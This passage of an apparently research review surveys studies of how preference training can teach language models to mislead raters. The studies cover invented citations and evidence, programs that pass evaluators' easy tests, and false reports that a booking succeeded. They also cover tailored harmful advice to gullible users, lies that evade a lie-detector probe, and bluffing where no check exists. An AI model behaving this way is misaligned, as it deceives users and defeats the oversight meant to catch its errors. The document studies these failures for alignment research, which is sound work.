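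People rarely checked the citations. They moved the mouse over one in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10 percent. In the other answers, they couldn't see where the links led. A random link presented as a source is a kind of invented evidence, and people can't have caught it much more than 10 percent of the time, however obvious the mismatch would have been to anyone who looked.

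People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked, but this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust. Ding and colleagues had predicted the association because they theorized that people check what they already doubt. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Their ratings of the chatbot's later answers did not fall after checking, either.

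These answers came from a capable model, and the researchers did not plant any errors in them, so the experiment does not measure whether a citation makes people miss a false claim. It shows that a policy can gain a little trust by adding a link, and that most people will not look at where the link goes.

### Citations and preference

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) gathered about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes between March and May 2025 on a public website where two anonymous language models with web search answered the same question. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference between two scores, much as a reward model does, and added features of the answers to the model.

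Answers with more citations won more often (coefficient 0.209). In an otherwise even contest, an increase of one unit in the normalized citation count would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent. Longer answers also won more often (coefficient 0.334). They have room for more citations, so some of the advantage of citations could come from length.

For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model split each answer into claims and compare every claim with the web page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. Users seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Some irrelevant pages were on a related subject, and some claims went only slightly beyond what the page said,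 so a user would have had to open the page and read it carefully to notice the problem.

These are correlations, and a language model supplied the labels. The users' votes are also noisy. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. But the noise doesn't explain why irrelevant citations did almost as well as relevant ones.

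*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found a different result on the number of citations. The study analyzed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers chose between answers to scientific questions and could open the cited sources. It adjusted for the length of the answers and for how much content was unique to each. An answer whose citation count was one standard deviation higher relative to its rival's was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. The study also measured how evenly an answer drew on different sources, rather than citing the same few repeatedly. An answer one standard deviation higher on this measure was 1.8 points more likely to win.

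Researchers judging scientific answers may be less impressed by a long list of references than members of the public are. Access to the sources may matter less than it seems, because the citations in Search Arena also pointed to web pages. The two studies also adjusted for different things. Ding and colleagues' result is compatible with both studies, because they found that people trusted an answer more if it had any citation but not significantly more if it had five instead of one, and Hou and colleagues included only comparisons in which both answers had at least one.

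A second, much smaller dataset, ResearchQA, hints at what such readers do penalize. Annotators with PhD-level training compared answers that had numbered citations and a reference list at the end. Sometimes a number had no entry in the list, or an entry had no number. Hou and colleagues found that an answer with one standard deviation more of these mismatches was 10.1 points less likely to win. Readers can spot a missing entry without opening a source, but they have to read the source to notice that a citation is irrelevant. The estimate is fragile because it rests on 169 comparisons between the same two models. If one model produced more mismatches and was also worse in other ways, the estimate would include the effect of those other flaws.

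### Judges that are language models

Developers often use language models in place of human judges, so Hou and colleagues had four models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are general-purpose models, while Skywork is trained specifically as a reward model. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when each feature increases by one standard deviation.

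| Feature | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations, SciArena | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations, SciArena | −3.5 | −2.1 | not significant | not significant | −12.8 |
| More diverse citations, ResearchQA | +11.7 | +7.8 | +8.8 | not significant | not significant |
| More citations, ResearchQA | −6.5 | not significant | not significant | not significant | not significant |
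| More mismatched citations, ResearchQA | −10.1 | not significant | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Longer answer, ResearchQA | +21.4 | +9.1 | +11.2 | +5.9 | not significant |

On SciArena, all four judges rewarded diversity several times as strongly as people did, and Skywork penalized additional citations nearly four times as strongly. On ResearchQA, people penalized mismatched references, but none of the four judges did. A policy trained against one of these judges could therefore learn habits that human raters would not have taught it, and could go unpenalized for an error that they would have noticed.

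Hou and colleagues also tampered with the reference lists in the ResearchQA answers while leaving the text alone. They replaced publication years with wrong past years or future ones, shuffled the words in titles, or swapped web addresses between references so that the links led to the wrong papers. Wrong years and shuffled titles lowered an answer's popularity with every judge by 6 to 20 points. Swapped addresses lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the judges. All four judges penalized wrong past years more than future years, even though future years are plainly impossible.

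These judges responded to how a reference looks, but relatively little to whether its link leads anywhere useful. They might therefore rate invented references favorably if the titles are well formed and the dates believable. Hou and colleagues leave open how much the validity of citations affects the judges. They also stress that their results are correlations, but point out that a judge can learn to rely on a feature even if it did not influence the people in the training data.

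### Subject, expertise and time

The example of the assistant that invents books on local history assumes that raters are more likely to catch errors on some subjects than on others. Little direct evidence supports this. Cecil and Freedman's annotators missed errors in medical answers, but to compare medicine with another subject, the same people would have to judge both, with the same time and tools. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this, or to have systematically varied expertise or time limits and reported a catch rate for each subject.

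Ding and colleagues provide the closest thing to a test. They sorted participants' questions into political, factual and complex ones and found no significant difference in how often people checked the citations. But men, liberals and city dwellers checked more often than other participants. This supports the optimists, because a policy usually has no information about who is reading its answer. However, participants also checked more when there were more citations, and the number of citations is visible to the policy. Of those who saw five citations, 58 percent checked at least one, compared with 25 percent of those who saw one.

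A claim's topic affects whether people want evidence for it. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which should have a citation. In 2,596 pairs, people chose medical sentences over every other category, by margins from 57 to 76 percent. A rater who wants a source for a medical claim may be more likely to check the claim but could still miss an error, and Ando and Harada did not measure checking.

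Ando and Harada also tested how well language models could predict these choices. Agreement with people ranged from 50 percent, which is chance, for the smallest model to 63 percent for the best. They then trained five models on about half of the pairs. Agreement rose by roughly 9 to 12 percent of its previous level in three of them and fell slightly in the other two. These results could mean that people's reactions to text are hard to predict, even for models trained on a great deal of human writing. But only one person judged each pair, and some of those choices must have been close to arbitrary. If so, no predictor could get far above 60 percent, and the models might be closer to the limit than they appear.

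The time raters have probably matters a great deal, and in Hosking and colleagues' study they seem to have had little. Crowdworkers received £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for errors, and the median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. This implies that a typical worker spent under three minutes looking for several kinds of error in each of two answers, so it isn't surprising that they seldom found the factual ones. Raters agreed least about factual errors and most about refusals, which are immediately obvious.

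Other studies also suggest that raters disagree about where the errors are. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same two sets of texts, and each found between 144 and 176 errors in each set. Even ignoring the type of error, their agreement was only 0.28 on one set and 0.34 on the other, where 1 means identical markings and 0 means no overlap. If raters miss different errors, a policy can learn less from any one rater's misses.

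Low agreement can also mean that raters mark things that aren't errors. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test marked errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from data. The researchers judged only about 45 percent of 108 sampled marks to be correct. Two raters who each raise many false alarms will disagree even if they miss the same real errors.

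Disagreement between raters matters less than it first appears for a policy trained with RLHF. The reward model's input is usually only the prompt and the answer, so it learns something like the raters' average reaction to an answer of that kind. If most raters tend to miss errors in confident answers, the average will reflect that tendency.

### Predicting a missed error from cues alone

No published study seems to have measured how well surface cues predict the errors that raters miss. Such a study would start with errors that careful checkers had confirmed and record which of them ordinary raters penalized. It would then fit a predictor using only features such as subject, tone and the presence of a link, and test it on new errors. The closest result comes from Wen and colleagues' work with programmers, in which two simple tests tracked the programmers' verdicts.

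Hosking and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much tone helps predict which errors raters miss. This assumes that the last column of their table gives true detection rates, and that half of the wrong answers are cautious and half assertive. Someone who always guessed "missed" would then be right 67 percent of the time, and someone who knew the tone would be right 74 percent of the time. By the same calculation as in the worked example, tone would provide about 0.20 bits of information per wrong answer, so a policy could recover the ten bits needed to describe the exception after about 50 wrong answers.

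That comparison uses the two extremes. If half of the wrong answers are assertive and half have no instruction about tone, raters miss most of the errors in both groups. Always guessing "missed" is right 85 percent of the time, and knowing the tone doesn't improve that. Tone then gives only about 0.02 bits per answer about whether raters will catch the error, so it would take roughly 460 wrong answers to make up the ten bits. The optimists are right that this exception is harder to learn. But the detection rates, 9 and 21 percent, are both below the 25 percent at which inventing references stopped raising the expected score under the scores assumed earlier. A policy scored by such raters would therefore gain by inventing references in either tone, without predicting which errors they will catch.

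The policy also controls its tone, but not the subject of the question. If raters miss more errors in one subject than in another, the policy can exploit this only by learning to treat the two subjects differently. It can exploit raters missing more errors in assertive answers by sounding certain about everything. The incentive to do so could be strong, because Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated it, although this may be partly because better answers sound more confident.

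RLHF may make models sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models in the study at the same level of quality. Command 52B, which its developers had fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning on its own answers, sounded less assertive. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the two models also differed in size and training data.

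## Experiments that train models on human approval

Training one model on human approval and having people judge its answers before and after tests RLHF more cleanly than comparing finished models. Wen and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (September 2024), using about 150 hours of work by human evaluators.

### Reading questions and programs

They chose two tasks on which people often misjudge answers but a computer can check them. The reading task came from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They cut each question to two choices, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of hard problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if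 it passed every test.

Both policies had 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 7B first learned the reading task by imitating answers and arguments from an earlier study, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B first learned to program by imitating reference solutions. Both were then trained with reinforcement learning, using two reward models for reading and a simple rule about tests for programming. One reward model was trained to imitate the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. The other was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two models.

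To measure the effect, Wen and colleagues recruited 45 people to judge the reading answers and 20 to judge the programs. They dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a practice round, which left 35 readers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, and 10 programmers, who were students of computer science or electronic engineering. The remaining evaluators were therefore probably more careful than typical raters. Readers had 3 minutes for each answer. Programmers had 10 minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. Each person saw a question only once and didn't know which version of the model had answered it.

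### Two easy tests

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to find out how people check programs. Their evaluators relied heavily on tests they wrote themselves, about 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as large integers. The researchers based the reward on this habit, giving a program one point if it passed the two simplest of its APPS tests and zero otherwise. A test counted as simple if many of the programs the policy wrote before reinforcement learning passed it.

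They later found that this rule correlated with human verdicts from the main study at 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49. The verdicts of two humans judging programs correlated with each other at 0.63.

This is direct evidence that predicting what human raters will catch can take little computation. The rule uses no information about people, such as what a programmer knows, what she finds suspicious or how long she has. Yet it matches a programmer's verdict almost as well as another programmer's verdict does, and better than the truth does.

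It is possible to predict an evaluator's verdict better than another person's verdict does, though, because each evaluator adds their own errors and guesses. If those are independent, a perfect predictor of the evaluators' shared judgment would correlate with any one evaluator's verdicts at about 0.79, the square root of 0.63. By that standard, the two tests account for about 55 percent of the variation in the shared judgment, and true correctness accounts for about 38 percent. A policy that modeled its evaluators in more detail or used more cues could still do considerably better than the two tests.

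The correlations also include correct programs, which pass both tests and often win approval, so part of the 0.59 comes from programs with no mistakes to catch. The correlation would probably be weaker on wrong programs alone. The policy also cannot run the tests as it writes, so it still has to learn which mistakes an easy input will expose. That seems much easier than learning how a particular programmer thinks.

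### More approval for the same mistakes

Reinforcement learning barely made the answers more correct, but people approved them more often.

| Training reward | Approval of all answers | Approval of wrong answers, before | Approval of wrong answers, after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
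| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Evaluators caught 59 percent of wrong reading answers before the policy was trained on the verdicts and 35 percent afterward. With the Chatbot Arena reward, the rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, and on programs it fell from 70 to 52 percent. These rates count an answer of "unsure" as a catch. They come from questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, which makes the comparison fair but leaves only about 100 questions per task. The 18-point drop on programs is probably real, but its size is uncertain with so few questions.

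About half the reading answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in approval of wrong answers should have raised overall approval by about 12 points. With the reward model trained on verdicts, overall approval rose by only 6.0 points. Unless the samples explain the gap, evaluators must also have become less willing to approve correct answers, because the policy had made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

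The evaluators worked at least as hard when judging the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained version's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the reward.

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' explanations to find out what training had changed. On the reading task, the policy had invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence fit the argument. In one case, the policy backed a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, an argument might begin by defending one choice and end by defending the other,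 which evaluators noticed.

The remaining errors in the programs were harder to find. Evaluators often looked first for code that would crash on extreme inputs, and the trained policy wrote less of it. Its wrong programs could also pass every test an evaluator wrote, usually three to five, although training had never included those tests. Wrong programs from before training typically failed the evaluator's first test. One wrong program from the trained policy passed all four of the evaluator's tests and convinced the evaluator completely, but it passed only 26.8 percent of the tests in APPS. Wen and colleagues describe individual cases but give no rate, so it is unclear how often wrong programs passed all of an evaluator's tests.

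### A control and a failed probe

To check whether the flawed rewards were responsible, the researchers trained the same models with rewards for correctness. On the reading task, the policy earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and on the programming task, only for passing all the tests. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. The answers became more correct, approval rose slightly or fell, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. The reading reward didn't depend on the quality of the policy's arguments, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. On the programming task, evaluators' confidence became a better predictor of whether the program worked.

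Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had built one by recording a model's activity when it affirmed and when it denied being a helpful AI. They used the difference between the two recordings as a direction and scored other outputs by how far their activity lay along it. This worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the policy trained with the two easy tests, even the best of several versions of the probe did little better than guessing.

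The probe may have failed because the policy had no internal state that distinguished honest from misleading work. That would fit a rule learned from surface cues, since following such a rule involves no decision to mislead. But a model with 7 billion parameters may not have known which of its programs were wrong, and a different probe might have succeeded, so the failure is weak evidence about what the policy had learned.

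### Missing stories

Much of the reading result may come from a flaw in the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the study and examined its code. With the original setup and the Chatbot Arena reward, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, some choosing A and others B.

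The code had cut the stories down to 482 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, it judged that 86 to 88 percent lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never received the story at all, only the question, the two choices and the argument. They therefore could not check any claim about the story and could penalize only arguments that sounded wrong. Because the training contained no checkable cases in which the policy could have learned honesty, it cannot show whether honesty would have spread from such cases to uncheckable ones.

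They then gave both models the whole story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but again withheld most of the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as the reward rising while accuracy falls.

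This further run complicates their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original pattern, because accuracy stopped falling while the text was still missing. Their definition is also narrower than the original finding, because people may approve more wrong answers from a policy whose accuracy stays flat. Chandna and colleagues did not have people evaluate their policies' answers. They reran only one of the three setups, though they expect the same problem in the other reading setup, whose reward model also had no access to the story.

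The critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that common training software also shortens long texts, and that the missing story was meant to imitate a person with too little time to check a long article. They also say that they designed the rewards to be flawed but did not design the deception that resulted. A commenter objects that the paper presented its setup as standard practice, unlike studies that build in flaws on purpose. The objection seems fair, because a rater who skims an article still catches some false claims about it, whereas a reward model without the article catches them only by luck.

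The programming result has held up better. The training code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the policy toward dense code. But the critics say in the LessWrong version that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on programs. The 0.59 correlation depends even less on the training, because it compares verdicts with test results on finished programs. No one seems to have repeated the human part of the study with corrected training.

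### Which policy the programmers faced

These policies did not learn honest avoidance, since they gave wrong answers about as often as before. But the tasks gave them little opportunity to learn it. The policy had to pick an answer and defend it, or submit a program, and had no option to decline. When it could not solve a problem, it could raise its score only by making a wrong answer look better.

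The policy passed tests it had never encountered, and Wen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to predict people's tests. A simpler explanation is that training on two easy tests taught it to write programs that work on easy inputs. The evaluators also wrote easy tests, which such programs would pass no matter who wrote them.

The trained programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on testing. This was most likely a side effect that happened to make the programs harder to evaluate, though it too looks like a strategy against people. The training reward depended only on the results of running the programs, so it could not have rewarded obscurity for confusing a reader.

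The result is therefore closest to surface-cue avoidance, since errors disappeared only where easy inputs would expose them. But the experiment cannot rule out evaluator modeling, because every program faced the same reward rule and nothing in the prompt indicated who would judge it.

### Users who differ

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from two kinds of simulated users and gave the models signs that distinguished the two. The users were played mostly by Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was also the model that training started from. The simulated users rated each conversation from 1 to 10. For training, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

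In one setting, the policy acted as a therapy chatbot for people struggling with habits such as gambling, smoking or theft. Most simulated users rated it well for sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers call gameable, rated it well for encouraging the habit. Before each conversation, the policy received notes on the user, supposedly from earlier sessions. The notes gave gameable users traits such as treating the chatbot's advice as absolute truth, and described the others as independent people who make their own decisions.

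Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage those users' habits while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. It scored the same on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language as before training. This result is evidence against the optimists' fourth premise. A policy that gave everyone sound advice would have received a lower rating in only one conversation in fifty, so its average rating would have been nearly the same, but training still produced the policy that treated gameable users differently.

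This isn't surprising by the measure in the worked example. When 2 percent of users are gameable, notes that identify them perfectly provide about 0.14 bits per conversation, which would offset the ten bits it takes to describe the exception after about 70 conversations. The training method may also have given rare users more influence. If it ranked all conversations together, gameable users could have supplied almost a third of the examples marked as good, despite being 2 percent of users.

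Williams and colleagues then varied the signs that distinguished the users, this time making half of them gameable.

| What told the two kinds of users apart | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| Notes on whether the user was gullible or independent | To encourage only gullible users |
| No notes, but a fairly clear difference in the first message | The same, and faster |
| No notes, and only a subtle difference in the first message | Little after one exchange, but it had no trouble with two |
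| Identical first messages, so only later replies could help | Harmful replies to 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others |
| Notes in which gameable users liked red and the others blue | To encourage only users who liked red, faster than with the gullibility notes |

The color experiment is the cleanest demonstration of surface-cue avoidance in this group of studies. Liking red has nothing to do with being easily led, so the policy could only have learned from the ratings that these users would reward bad advice. The researchers suggest that the policy learned more slowly from the gullibility notes because a model with safety training is extra careful with a user who seems gullible. If so, a preference for red did not trigger that caution.

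The color was designed to predict perfectly whether a user was gameable, and the researchers tested it with half of the users gameable, not 2 percent. Real signs would be less reliable. When the opening messages were identical, the policy often misjudged users. Williams and colleagues expect its behavior in such cases to depend on how common gameable users are. If very few users are gameable, encouraging a user of uncertain type would usually lose points.

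They also had a policy trained with 10 percent gameable users write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified bad advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the notes, and only rarely gave an openly manipulative motive. Some of the reasoning mentioned the user's dependence on the chatbot, which might be a sign of evaluator modeling. But written reasoning may not reflect what determines a model's answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from it.

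Simulated users are a limited substitute for people. The researchers claimed only that a few real users might give similar feedback. Since the policy and most of the users ran on the same model, the users may also have been unusually easy for the policy to predict. However, the researchers found similar behavior when they trained Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, while users reveal themselves through what they write and, with memory features, through earlier conversations. This should make it harder for a model to predict what a particular rater will catch. Flattery takes less information, because the model only needs to find an opinion in the prompt and agree with it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues,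 who found that evaluators in one of Anthropic's preference datasets were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimizing against preference models sometimes made responses less truthful. Williams and colleagues' policy likewise inferred users' political views from their questions and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the views were.

### Filtering out the harmful conversations

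In another of their settings, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false reports of success stopped, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was specifically told that hiding an error from the user counts as deception, yet it let much of this subtler steering through. The policy still wasn't honest about the error, because an honest report still got a bad rating. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as three quarters of the data, improved the models' benchmark scores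 but did little to reduce the bad advice in the therapy setting.

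## Experiments that train models against a known, imperfect checker

Studies of human raters can only estimate how many errors the raters miss. Researchers can instead train a model against a checker whose errors they control. Because they know which outputs are false and which of those the checker penalized, they can set the catch rate and count the falsehoods that remain after training. If hardly any remain, the model has learned to avoid falsehoods whether or not the checker would catch them. If many remain and the checker misses nearly all of them, the model has learned to produce falsehoods that get past it, and the dispute is about how much the model had to learn to do that.

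These experiments use two training methods. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to one prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one in a fixed set of pairs, without using a reward model or the policy's own answers. The usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model, or reference model, is called a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

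### A lie detector that shapes the labels

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses 65,000 scenarios in which a language model has something to hide. In one, a glitch has made an app recommend unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each scenario comes with a truthful answer and a lie, defined as an answer that the prompt directly contradicts. The truth is always in the prompt, so a model that lies has the information it needs to answer truthfully.

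The lie detector was a probe on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of an answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5 percent of the scenarios and could adjust its catch rate by changing the score needed to raise an alarm. It caught about 91 percent of lies when set to flag 1 percent of truthful answers, and about 68 percent when set to flag 0.1 percent.

A fixed rule chose between pairs of answers in place of human raters. It gave an uncaught lie 2 points, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1, then used a logistic function to convert the difference in points into the probability of choosing each answer. An uncaught lie beat the truth about 73 percent of the time, and a caught lie beat it about 12 percent of the time (the 2025 paper reports 5 percent, but its reward values imply 12). The detector influenced training only through these choices. For GRPO, a reward model was trained on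 the choices, and the policy was trained on the reward model's scores.

The trained policies did not lie without regard to the detector. A policy that did would earn less than an honest one whenever the catch rate t was above one third, because a lie earns 2 − 3t points on average.

| Training method | Catch rate when labeling | Average reward of a lie in the training pairs | Lies among the trained policy's answers |
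|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

The last column comes from 100 test prompts for each policy. Llama 3.1 8B lied in about 22 percent of its answers before this training, often when the prompt described an assistant being forced to lie or when the lie was harmless.

Under GRPO, lying rose abruptly to over 85 percent of answers once the catch rate fell below roughly 70 to 75 percent. Cundy and Gleave had set that rate on lies that other language models wrote for the dataset. At 70 percent, a typical lie from the training pairs earned −0.1 points, against 1 point for the truth, so these policies cannot have been telling typical lies. They found lies that the detector they trained against missed nearly all of the time.

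In Cundy and Gleave's examples, some of these lies mixed a false claim with a partial admission, and others avoided the question. The detector also depended partly on wording. A false answer that the researchers wrote by hand with words common in truthful answers received a lie score of 0.07, while a plain version of the same lie scored above 0.999. Yet the detector caught that lie in Russian and in verse, and it distinguished a true sentence from a false one that differed by only a few words, so its scores mostly reflected whether a statement was true. A policy could exploit the detector's sensitivity to style, but this weakness was less obvious than a missing link.

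The evasion was also incomplete, since many of the policy's lies scored below the alarm level but well above truthful answers. A lower alarm level would have caught more of them but also flagged more honest answers.

### Trial and error, and the pull of the starting model

DPO policies lied in fewer than 25 percent of their answers at realistic catch rates, and their lying rose gradually as the catch rate fell. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference from GRPO to exploration. A GRPO policy writes eight answers to each prompt and gets a score for each, so if one lie happens to score well, training makes similar lies more likely. A DPO policy sees one lie per scenario, written by another model, and can't easily learn from a single example which features of a lie got it past the detector.

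A policy can more easily learn how often the labels favor lying overall. At a catch rate of 82 percent, the rule favored the lie in about 23 percent of pairs, and the DPO policy lied in 15 percent of its answers. This partly supports the optimists, because a policy that can't find the exception learns something close to the average. But the average here included some lying, so the policy did not learn to avoid lying altogether.

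The KL penalty had a similar effect. With a catch rate of about 70 percent and a strong penalty, the share of lies under GRPO fell toward zero. When Cundy and Gleave reduced the penalty to less than half its usual weight, about 90 percent of answers were lies that the detector missed. At a catch rate of about 90 percent, the penalty mattered much less. The reference model had learned from the same labels but rarely lied, so keeping the trained model close to it also kept the trained model honest.

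With the weakest penalty, a hundredth of the usual weight, the policy began every answer with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest" and then inserted a few short phrases from the scenario. This is a clear case of a simple surface solution, because the policy can use the same opening for the finance officer and everyone else without any information about how the detector works. It is unclear whether the opening itself lowered the detector's score or only raised the reward model's. Either way, the policy controls its own opening, so it doesn't depend on getting a question on which lies go uncaught.

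The stock phrase is very short to describe, but it is far from how the reference model writes, so a strong KL penalty discourages it. This protection depends on the reference model's habits. If those habits included inventing references, the penalty would help preserve them.

A high catch rate protected the policy for a different reason, by leaving fewer uncaught lies to learn from. Cundy and Gleave used about 58,500 pairs for preference learning, so a catch rate of 70 percent leaves about 17,500 uncaught lies, while 95 percent leaves about 2,900. In one variant, they trained the reward model on the exact points for each answer instead of on choices between answers. This reward model recognized about 55 percent of uncaught lies at a catch rate of 70 percent, but only about 35 percent at 88 percent. Policies trained on its scores lied about 90 percent of the time at a catch rate of 70 percent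 and about a quarter of the time at 88 percent. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's better recognition fully explains such a large jump.

Policies trained with this better-informed reward model also began to lie at higher catch rates than those trained with the ordinary one. This is a concern for larger models, which usually need fewer examples to learn a distinction and might therefore learn to identify uncaught lies even when they are rare.

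In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using a method similar to GRPO and holding divergence from the reference model constant across sizes. At a catch rate of 99 percent, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34 percent for the smallest model to 14 percent for the largest. A lie counted as undetected if it got past a detector that raised an alarm only at 99.9 percent certainty or higher. The downward trend was statistically robust at catch rates of 80 percent and above.

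The warning was partly right, because at catch rates up to 80 percent, larger reward models more reliably favored uncaught lies over the truth. But larger reference models lied less to begin with, and this effect was stronger. The trend therefore depends on training that keeps the policy near its reference model. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that very aggressive reinforcement learning may move a policy further from its reference model than their training did. They also had only a few runs of the largest model.

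They also found stock phrases. Nearly all answers from the smallest Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) opened with "Unfortunately", and many of these answers were truthful. The researchers suspect that the model had learned a style that earned a high reward whatever the content. A sign of honesty can be as easy to learn as honesty itself, and the truthful answers happened to have both.

### A claim that no test can refute

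In these scenarios, a lie had to get past a detector, but in other tasks the checker has no way to test a false claim. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to read a Python function and say whether it was correct. A model that answers BUGGY must also give an input on which the function fails, and a program can run the function on that input to check. No test can confirm the answer CORRECT, since a function can pass any number of tests and still have a bug.

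The reward was b points for CORRECT whether or not it was true, r points for BUGGY with a working counterexample, and nothing for BUGGY with one that failed. Answering CORRECT on a buggy program therefore always earned b points, and the checker never caught it. A policy can exploit this without understanding the checker or finding a cue in the prompt, because the answer that can't be checked is always the word CORRECT.

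An honest attempt is riskier. If the policy finds a working counterexample with probability p, an attempt earns pr points on average. Suppose GRPO collects n answers about one buggy program, of which k are bluffs and the rest are attempts. The group's expected average reward is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting this from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives:

advantage of a bluff = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

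advantage of an attempt = k/n × (pr − b)

Training should favor honest attempts when pr is greater than b. The mix of answers affects how strongly training pushes, but not the direction. One model found a working counterexample in 73.5 percent of its attempts before reinforcement learning (p = 0.735), and b was 0.3, so r had to be more than about 0.41 for training to favor honest attempts.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on two code models, on logic puzzles and on school mathematics. In the puzzles, the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. It earns b for answering that the statement follows, even without a valid proof. It earns r for answering that the statement doesn't follow, if it also correctly lists everything that does. In mathematics, the model gets the guaranteed reward for answering "I don't know", so a bluff is a false claim of ignorance. The models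 had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters.

Honesty here means the share of buggy programs, underivable statements or mathematics problems on which the model gives the checkable answer. The researchers say a run collapsed if it ended with honesty at or below 20 percent. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, but most runs with pr/b well below 1 did. Bottman and Oblomkov also describe related work in which Li and colleagues used the direction of the same push at the start of training to predict whether occasional audits would stop a model from cheating. The predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs.

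### The pull of the cases where the bluff is true

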